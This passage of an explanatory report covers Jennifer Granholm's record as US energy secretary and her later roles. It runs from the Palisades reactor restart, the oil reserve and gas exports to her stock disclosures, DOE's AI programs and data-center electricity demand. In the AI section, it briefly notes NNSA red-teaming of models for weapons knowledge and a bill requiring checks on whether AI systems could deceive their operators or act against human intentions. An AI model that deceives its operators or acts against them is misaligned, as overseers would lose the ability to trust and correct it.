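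Granholm's successor, Chris Wright, visited Palisades on October 29, 2026. He hoped the plant would restart by the end of November and predicted that it would by the end of the year, according to *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026* (Arney, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman who had voted against the bill that funded the restart, was also there and said that expanding nuclear power was a goal of the Trump administration.

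The November date passed without a restart. On November 30 the reactor held all 204 fuel assemblies but was still in cold shutdown, with its cooling water below 200°F, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the nuclear reaction and connect the generator to the grid. A restart in December is possible but would leave little time to fix further problems. The loan will take much longer to judge, because Holtec has to repay it from years of electricity sales. The plant's license expires in 2031, and Holtec plans to seek an extension to 2051.

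### Gasoline, gas exports and Oppenheimer

In November 2021, when gasoline cost about $3.40 a gallon, a Bloomberg Television host asked Granholm for her plan to increase American oil production. She laughed, called the question "hilarious" and said she wished she had a "magic wand". She then said that oil sells on a world market and that OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, had just decided against a larger increase in production. Republicans used the clip for years as evidence that she didn't care what drivers paid. She was right that an energy secretary has little power over the price, but laughing was a mistake.

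Granholm did have one tool for lowering gasoline prices, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, an emergency stock of crude oil that the Department of Energy (DOE) keeps in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Biden ordered DOE to sell 180 million barrels over about six months, the largest release ever. The Treasury estimated that this and similar sales by allied countries lowered gasoline prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. Republicans accused Biden of using up an emergency stock to help Democrats in the midterm elections, and the reserve did fall to its lowest level since the early 1980s. DOE sold the oil at about $95 a barrel and later bought some back at about $76, but by the time Granholm left, these purchases had replaced only about a third of the barrels. DOE also got Congress to cancel future sales of 140 million barrels.

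Her last big dispute was over natural gas exports. Companies need DOE's permission to export gas to countries that have no free trade agreement with the United States, and DOE can refuse if the exports are against the public interest. In January 2024 the administration paused new approvals while DOE studied how exports affect prices, security and the climate. The pause did not affect export terminals that already had permission. Gas companies and Republicans said it would make allies doubt they could rely on American gas, and a federal judge blocked it in July.

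DOE published the study in December 2024. Its long-range modeling found that unlimited exports could raise US wholesale gas prices by about 30% by 2050, and Granholm recommended a more cautious approach. The study came too late to change policy because President Donald Trump ended the pause on his first day in office. Granholm still held that view in August 2026, when she said that using all the export capacity the government has authorized would double exports and put "upward pressure on prices", according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *ICYMI* (2026), a transcript of her interview with Heatmap News alongside the Democratic senator Martin Heinrich.

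In December 2022, Granholm voided the 1954 decision to revoke J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. Oppenheimer had led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, revoked his clearance after a hearing about his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Historians and scientists had campaigned for years to reverse the decision, and Granholm did so because the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own rules. Oppenheimer had died in 1967, so her order had no practical effect, but it officially acknowledged that the government had treated him unfairly.

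### Her shareholdings

Granholm's stake in Proterra, an electric bus maker, became a problem soon after she took office. She had left the company's board but still held stock and options worth up to $5 million. In April 2021 Biden took a virtual tour of Proterra's factory, which Republicans called free advertising for a company his energy secretary partly owned. Senator John Barrasso asked DOE's inspector general to investigate. The department replied that Granholm had played no part in arranging the tour and was following her ethics agreement, which gave her 180 days to sell. She sold in May, well before the deadline, for a gain of about $1.6 million. Proterra went bankrupt in 2023.

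The agreement allowed her to hold the shares that long, so the tour was more a failure of White House planning than a breach of the rules by Granholm. But she could have avoided the dispute by selling them when she took office.

The second matter was a clear but minor violation of the STOCK Act, which requires senior officials to report stock trades within 45 days. In 2021 Granholm was late in reporting nine sales worth up to $240,000 in total. Her department called it an oversight and said that ethics officials had found no conflict of interest in the holdings.

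She made a more embarrassing mistake in April 2023, when she told a Senate committee that she owned no individual stocks, and she wrote to correct this in June. She had owned shares in six companies, which ethics officials had cleared, and had since sold them. She said she should have told the senators that she owned no *conflicting* stocks. She also disclosed that her husband had owned about $2,500 of stock in Ford, which had a direct interest in DOE's electric car policy. The sum was trivial, but after the late reports of 2021 she had good reason to check before answering.

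### Too slow or too hasty?

By the end of Granholm's term, auditors were worried about the slow pace of DOE's spending and the risk of rushing it. GAO found that DOE was not on track to lend the amounts Congress had authorized, according to the Energy Communities Alliance, which represents communities near DOE sites. GAO's main example was the program that issued the Palisades loan. That program had $250 billion in loan authority, which was due to expire in September 2026. Energy Central's *Here’s How Much Money Biden Actually Spent From the IRA* reports that DOE also lagged other agencies in committing its Inflation Reduction Act money, though it separately issued nearly $58 billion in clean-energy loans.

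In November 2024, DOE's inspector general warned that pressure to lend before the deadlines could lead the loan office to "cut corners" (Travis, *DOE funding from climate law ripe for fraud and abuse, IG warns*, 2024). A later inspection found weak controls in the $5.8 billion industrial program (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Opportunities to Improve Internal Control Gaps*, 2025). Wright's department said the findings supported its view that officials had "rushed" out billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Energy, *Inspector General Report Highlights Lack of Accountability in Green New Scam*, 2025).

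These criticisms are compatible because DOE spent its first years hiring staff, writing rules and negotiating contracts, then hurried to commit money before a new administration could stop it. Weak controls also don't prove that the projects were bad, and a report about the risk of waste is much weaker evidence of that than a list of failed projects.

Granholm now thinks slowness was the bigger mistake. In the August 2026 interview, she said that every Biden cabinet member looks at the Trump administration and thinks, "I should have broken more eggs", though she added that she did not mean breaking more laws. She said the negotiations over the Treasury's tax credit rules "took forever", and blamed process, lawyers and her own side for accepting the usual way of doing things. Heinrich agreed that some programs were ready only shortly before Trump turned them off.

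She also said of the Inflation Reduction Act that "we just didn't do a good job of selling it". By her count, companies had opened, expanded or announced 950 clean-energy factories because of the law, but few voters knew. She had given interviews on the main cable channels, where most people no longer get their news, and thought she should have used social media much more.

Her first explanation is stronger. She acknowledged there had been many groundbreakings but few ribbon-cuttings, so most of the promised workers had not been hired yet. Better publicity could hardly have made people grateful for jobs that didn't exist. The 950 also includes factories that companies had only announced, and some of those will never open.

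### What Chris Wright cancelled and kept

Wright has cancelled a large part of the grant program. The EFI Foundation (2026), an energy policy group led by Ernest Moniz, an energy secretary under Obama, found that DOE ended an unprecedented 345 projects in 2025. It also found that DOE committed only 2% of the $80 billion it had available that year for science and energy innovation. Most of the new awards came from competitions that Granholm's department had started.

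The cuts included $7.6 billion in clean-energy grants. In July 2026 DOE told a court that it had chosen these grants to cut "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state" (Walton, 2026, *Trump’s ‘vindictive’ use of energy, other grants sparks backlash*). That admission makes it hard to argue that DOE cut them because the projects were poor.

The administration marked 35 projects at the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations for termination. They were worth $6.4 billion and made up about a quarter of the office's projects and money. By November 2025 the administration had not yet withdrawn funds from any of them, and some recipients were appealing. The office had lost 85% of its staff by June 2025, which left about 40 employees to manage the remaining projects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities*.

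Wright has been more selective about loans. In January 2026, DOE said it had cancelled or was cancelling about $30 billion of the roughly $104 billion in loans and commitments it had inherited, and was revising about $54 billion more. He kept the Palisades loan and presented it as part of Trump's nuclear revival. By September 16, 2025, Holtec had received $491 million, about a third of the loan's maximum, according to DOE's *DOE Approves Sixth Loan Disbursement to Restart the Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025).

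In July 2025, Congress passed Trump's tax law, which ended the wind and solar tax credits early but kept those for battery storage. Granholm said in August 2026 that the deadline had an unintended benefit, because developers rushed to build before the credits expired. She wants Congress to restore the credits and add a new one for investment in the grid.

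## How did AI enter the Energy Department's work, and what has Granholm said about it?

DOE's national laboratories have invested in AI since the early 1960s, long before Granholm arrived, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023). They had suitable computers partly because of their work on nuclear weapons. Since the United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, the laboratories have relied heavily on simulations to check that the weapons still work. Those simulations and the training of large AI models both require enormous numbers of parallel calculations, so similar machines suit both. In 2018 DOE's Summit supercomputer in Tennessee became the fastest in the world. In 2019 Rick Perry, Trump's first energy secretary, opened an office to coordinate DOE's AI projects.

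Granholm's deputy, David Turk, told senators in *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023) that DOE's spending on supercomputers had helped develop critical parts of the hardware that companies use to train AI, and that AI methods had contributed to a breakthrough in nuclear fusion at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Turk was asking for a bigger role for DOE, so he had reason to emphasize its successes, but DOE did operate four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers.

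AI became a much more prominent part of DOE's work after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023, which set many of the department's new tasks. Turk and an official named Helena Fu explained most of the details, while Granholm's most specific remarks were about electricity.

### A research program without the money

Biden's order required DOE to set up an office for AI and other new technologies, which opened on December 12, 2023. Fu led the office and became DOE's chief AI officer. The office coordinated work on AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors across the 17 laboratories. Granholm said DOE was preparing so that the United States "leads the way in exploring those frontiers", as Dabbs (2023) reported in *DOE launches AI office*.

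The office's main project was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), which Turk announced in May 2024. He asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Fu said the program would work on problems that private companies wouldn't or couldn't invest in, not on chatbots that recommend trips or help with essays, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*.

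DOE published a roadmap for FASST in July 2024. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorize the program six days earlier, and the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* divides it into four parts:

- collecting scientific data and preparing it for training AI models
- building more energy-efficient supercomputers and other computing systems
- developing safe and trustworthy general models for science and national security
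- adapting those models to particular problems in science, energy and security.

DOE already had a small example of the last part, having worked with Microsoft to use AI to help find a battery material that needs 70% less lithium. This was a proof of concept, and a new material has to pass years of testing before anyone can sell it in a battery.

The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. Biden had requested $455 million, less than a fifth of the bill's annual amount. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, called FASST arguably Biden's most important AI initiative but thought it would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. The bill would only have authorized the spending, and Congress would have had to provide the money in separate laws.

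Granholm supported FASST in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), saying it would "provide a national capability in AI". But Congress did not pass the FASST bill before its term ended in January 2025, so the initiative never got the authorization or budget its supporters wanted.

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which DOE runs under Chris Wright. The mission combines the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research, and has in effect replaced FASST. The basic plan has survived the change of president much better than Granholm's clean-energy grants did.

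### Testing AI models for weapons knowledge

Biden's order also required DOE to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce information that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or attack critical infrastructure. The department had to develop guardrails to reduce those risks as well.

DOE was an obvious choice for the nuclear part. To judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is dangerous, a tester has to know whether it is correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. Turk similarly told the Senate that AI companies could not know all the relevant threats because the intelligence and national security agencies hold much of the information. By then the laboratories of the NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, were analyzing the outputs of companies' models. By May 2024 the NNSA was also red-teaming models, which means deliberately trying to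 get harmful output from them.

Two documents released in October 2024 made this role more formal. A White House national security memorandum put the NNSA in charge of the government's tests for nuclear and radiological risks, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). DOE and the Commerce Department then announced an agreement, signed earlier that year, to test advanced models together. The laboratories would lend their expertise to Commerce's US AI Safety Institute. One aim was to develop classified tests for chemical and biological risks, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Secrecy is sensible here, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the tests are.

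Granholm's statements were general. She said of the Commerce agreement that the government was "committed to advancing AI safety", and she welcomed the memorandum mainly because it would help the United States stay ahead in AI and let the industry grow quickly on clean energy. Turk was more specific about the dangers, warning the Senate about manipulation, discrimination, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and "unintended behaviors". The Manchin-Murkowski bill would also have required DOE to evaluate whether AI systems could deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions. Granholm addressed neither of those two risks in her statements on the memorandum and the Commerce agreement.

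Granholm raised a different concern at a meeting of her advisory board in October 2023, one closer to her experience as governor of Michigan than to her responsibility for nuclear weapons. She hoped machine learning would "make work better for workers", but wanted the government to be "thoughtful" about how AI would affect their lives as factories returned to the United States.

### Would there be enough electricity?

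On March 6, 2024, Granholm told an audience in Washington that the growing demand for electricity from AI and cryptocurrencies "was literally keeping me up last night", as Dabbs (2024) reported in *Granholm on AI, climate law and solar ‘big-footing’*. Later that month, around the announcement of the Palisades loan, she said, "AI itself isn't a problem, because AI could help to solve the problem", according to Axios' *Granholm eyes talks with Big Tech on AI power needs* (2024). She was referring to the demand for power, not dismissing AI's dangers.

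Granholm's main example of how AI could help was permitting for new energy projects. In April the Energy Department announced $13 million for AI tools to speed up siting and environmental reviews, according to its *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America’s Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Faster reviews would help, but developers also need equipment, workers, financing and a grid connection.

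Granholm also wanted to speed up talks with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and DOE was exploring whether the companies could host small nuclear reactors beside their data centers. She acknowledged that permits and costs were obstacles. No company had built a commercial reactor of this kind in the United States, and utilities did not want the financial risk of going first.

In the spring her advisory board set up a working group on power for data centers. The group reported at the end of July that companies were asking to connect sites of 300 to 1,000 megawatts within one to three years, which was straining local grids. Palisades, for comparison, has a capacity of 800 megawatts.

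By August Granholm sounded more confident. When reporters asked if there would be enough energy for AI, she answered, "yes, yes we will", according to Axios' *Granholm confident in quenching AI's energy thirst* (2024). She pointed out that officials already expected electricity demand to double by 2050 as people switched to electric cars and heating. This was a weak reassurance, because a grid that can double in 26 years might still be unable to serve a huge new customer within two years. In a sign of strain, PJM, the largest regional grid operator, had just announced that the price it pays power plants to be available in future would rise by about 800%.

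Granholm met technology executives at the White House on September 12. The next day in Atlanta, she said that bills can't "go up for everybody to supply these data centers", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2024). She believed the companies understood that they would have to bring their own energy. Two weeks later, she urged AI companies to supply clean power for their new data centers. She warned that if ordinary people had to pay the extra cost, there would be "no desire to see these data centers permitted", E&E News reported.

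The warning was sound. By the summer of 2026, Granholm counted more than 100 local moratoria on data centers, in both Republican and Democratic states, though electricity bills were not the only reason. Her remedy was less convincing because it relied on companies to act voluntarily. When she gave her Atlanta speech, Georgia's largest utility was building new gas- and oil-burning units, partly to serve data centers.

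### How much growth did she expect?

Granholm gave a 15% estimate that September, but two accounts of it differ. She told the Atlanta audience that DOE projected data centers alone could raise national electricity demand by 15% over ten years. Axios' *Energy secretary says U.S. can meet increasing demand* (2024) paraphrases her as estimating, at an event in New York that month, 15% growth "in the next few years from AI alone".

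The second version is hard to reconcile with the best-known forecast of the time. The Electric Power Research Institute, a utility-funded research group, had projected that data centers could rise from 4% of US electricity use in 2023 to 9% in 2030. Those percentages are shares of total use, while Granholm's 15% is growth in the total, so the numbers need converting before they can be compared.

Suppose the country used 100 units of electricity in 2023, with 4 going to data centers and 96 to everything else. If everything else stayed at 96, data centers would need about 9.5 units to reach 9% of the total, because 9.5 ÷ (96 + 9.5) = 0.09. Total demand would grow by 5.5%. If other uses grew by 10%, data centers would need 10.4 units for the same share, and their growth would add 6.4% to total demand. For data centers alone to raise total demand by 15%, they would need 19 units, or 16.5% of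 the new total.

The New York version is more than twice the institute's forecast, even though it covers only AI and the forecast covers all data centers. The Atlanta version is much closer. If data centers kept growing at the institute's implied rate of about 13% a year, they would add about 11% to total demand between 2024 and 2034. Granholm probably left out the time frame in New York, or Axios shortened what she said, so the Atlanta version is the better one to quote.

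DOE published its own forecast that December, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and the laboratory expected them to use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to DOE's *Electricity Demand Growth Resource Hub*. The top of that range was higher than the institute's 9% forecast, and for a date two years earlier. Granholm responded, "We can meet this growth with clean energy."

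### Edison, DGA Group and New Jersey

Granholm left office on January 20, 2025. On April 1 she joined the boards of Edison International and its subsidiary Southern California Edison, a utility that supplies 15 million people. Later that month she became a senior counselor at DGA Group, where she advises companies and investors on subjects including nuclear power, the grid, AI and data centers, according to DGA Group's *Former U.S. Secretary of Energy and Two-term Governor of Michigan Jennifer Granholm* (2025). She will not register as a lobbyist, Soraghan (2025) reported in *Granholm gets a K Street gig at DGA Group*.

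Critics on the left and the right objected. In *Granholm Cashes In*, Shaw (2025) wrote that she was taking money from firms tied to fossil fuel and utility interests that had lobbied her while she was in office. Edison's leaders had headed a powerful industry lobbying group during her term. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation pointed out that Southern California Edison belonged to a group of California organizations that received $600 million from DOE in August 2024. It quoted Michael Chamberlain, who runs a watchdog group, on the Biden administration's "revolving door".

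Neither article shows that Granholm favored Edison in return for a job. The grant went to several organizations, and DOE funded grid projects across the country. But officials who expect to work for an industry have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Her experience at DOE is also much of what these firms are paying for. DGA's announcement did not name her clients, so the public can't easily tell whether they benefit from the policies she recommends.

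Her next public role was in New Jersey, where electricity bills had recently risen by double-digit percentages. Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, had campaigned for governor on a promise to stop the increases. In November 2025 she chose Granholm and Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, to lead her transition team on energy costs. Their January 2026 report described "an affordability crisis" that was also eroding public trust (Energy Affordability and Reliability Action Team, 2026).

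### Her conditions for data centers

In the interview with Heatmap News that the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee released in August 2026, the host asked Granholm whether anyone had forecast this scale of demand. "No, no," she said. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, had raised its forecast for data center power demand in 2035 by 80% since December 2025.

DOE had sounded more certain in 2024. Fu told an audience in July that the rise in demand "has been planned for", according to Axios' *Rise in energy demand ‘has been planned for,’ DOE leader says* (2024). In its December announcement, the department said it had "anticipated this growing demand trend". DOE foresaw that demand would rise, but not by how much. Granholm was also careful about the new forecasts, noting that chips might become more efficient and that local opposition might stop some projects.

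She said that if she were running for office, she would allow "no data centers in my state unless you do these five things". When the host asked her to name them, she listed six:

- The company, not other ratepayers, covers the costs it creates.
- It brings its own clean energy.
- It makes a long-term commitment and pays an exit fee if it leaves early.
- It uses water responsibly.
- It is flexible about when it draws power from the grid.
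- It signs a community benefit agreement, which might include jobs, training and apprenticeships.

She may have meant the first five as the minimum and the agreement as an extra, though she said companies "must" sign one. The exit fee, which people often overlook, is important because a utility may spend decades recovering the cost of a new power line. If the data center closes after five years, other customers could have to pay the rest.

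Granholm credited the list to Gretchen Whitmer, Michigan's governor. *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Whitmer's plan combined new laws with a pledge for companies to sign. Granholm wanted the legislature or state regulators to make the conditions binding, whereas in 2024 she had mostly trusted companies to volunteer. She suggested that the federal government set minimum rules and that states add to them.

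She also suggested that a hyperscaler could pay for solar panels, batteries or heat pumps in nearby homes, and that the grid could then use the batteries together as a "virtual power plant". Her example was Voltus, a company planning to offer PJM 100 megawatts from equipment that customers already own. Residents would benefit from the data center, but 100 megawatts is only a tenth to a third of what one of the large sites in her advisers' 2024 report would need.

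The host objected that companies would build in Texas instead. Granholm replied that communities everywhere now have leverage and that the next place might insist on the same terms. She admitted that some companies might still leave. Her strategy works only if many places hold out, and a poor town that needs the tax revenue has good reason not to. Federal minimum rules would address this problem better than local bargaining.

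She also doubted that gas would power most data centers, because companies must wait years for gas turbines but can get solar panels and batteries within months. Her argument is strong on equipment, but a solar farm also needs permits and a grid connection, and she complained in the same interview about how long those take.

### The permitting bill

Granholm said it was "insane" that a transmission line could take ten years or more. Frustrated with Congress, she suggested AI might let the country "leapfrog" it. Google was working with PJM on software that could study many power plant connection requests together instead of one after another. Senator Martin Heinrich, her fellow guest, said a federal regulator had told his committee that an analysis that once took over 600 days now took ten.

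The host thought AI could also have the opposite effect, by helping people file more documents for officials to review. Heinrich still wanted a new law. AI can shorten a study, but it can't change what the law requires or overrule an official who refuses a permit.

Heinrich was then negotiating such a law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change environmental review and make it easier to build transmission lines. In October 2026 Granholm warned that Trump's attacks on renewable energy could make Democrats walk away from the deal, according to *Granholm's permitting warning to Trump and fellow Democrats* (Harder, 2026). Heinrich had similarly complained in the summer that the White House kept doing things that "poison the well", such as ordering work on offshore wind farms to stop.

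A week later the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which gave them another reason to abandon the bill. Opponents argued that the party could write a better one in 2027. Jared Huffman, the Democrat likely to lead the House Natural Resources Committee, wanted to keep the transmission provisions and drop the changes to environmental law. Trembath (2026), defending the bill in *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit*, reports that Heinrich refused to wait and that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, another Democrat, saw no guarantee of another compromise that could pass the Senate. The two senators had the better argument about timing, since Trump will still be president in 2027 and could veto a bill written to suit Democrats.

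Supporters in the clean energy industry say the bill would help renewables and the grid more than fossil fuels, but some environmentalists disagree, according to Canary Media's *Permitting reform is a big, controversial bet for the energy transition*. Easier reviews would help pipelines as well as wind farms, and a hostile administration could still obstruct the wind farms. Environmental groups were still fighting the bill in early December, though they considered its transmission reforms vital, according to St. John's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (2026).
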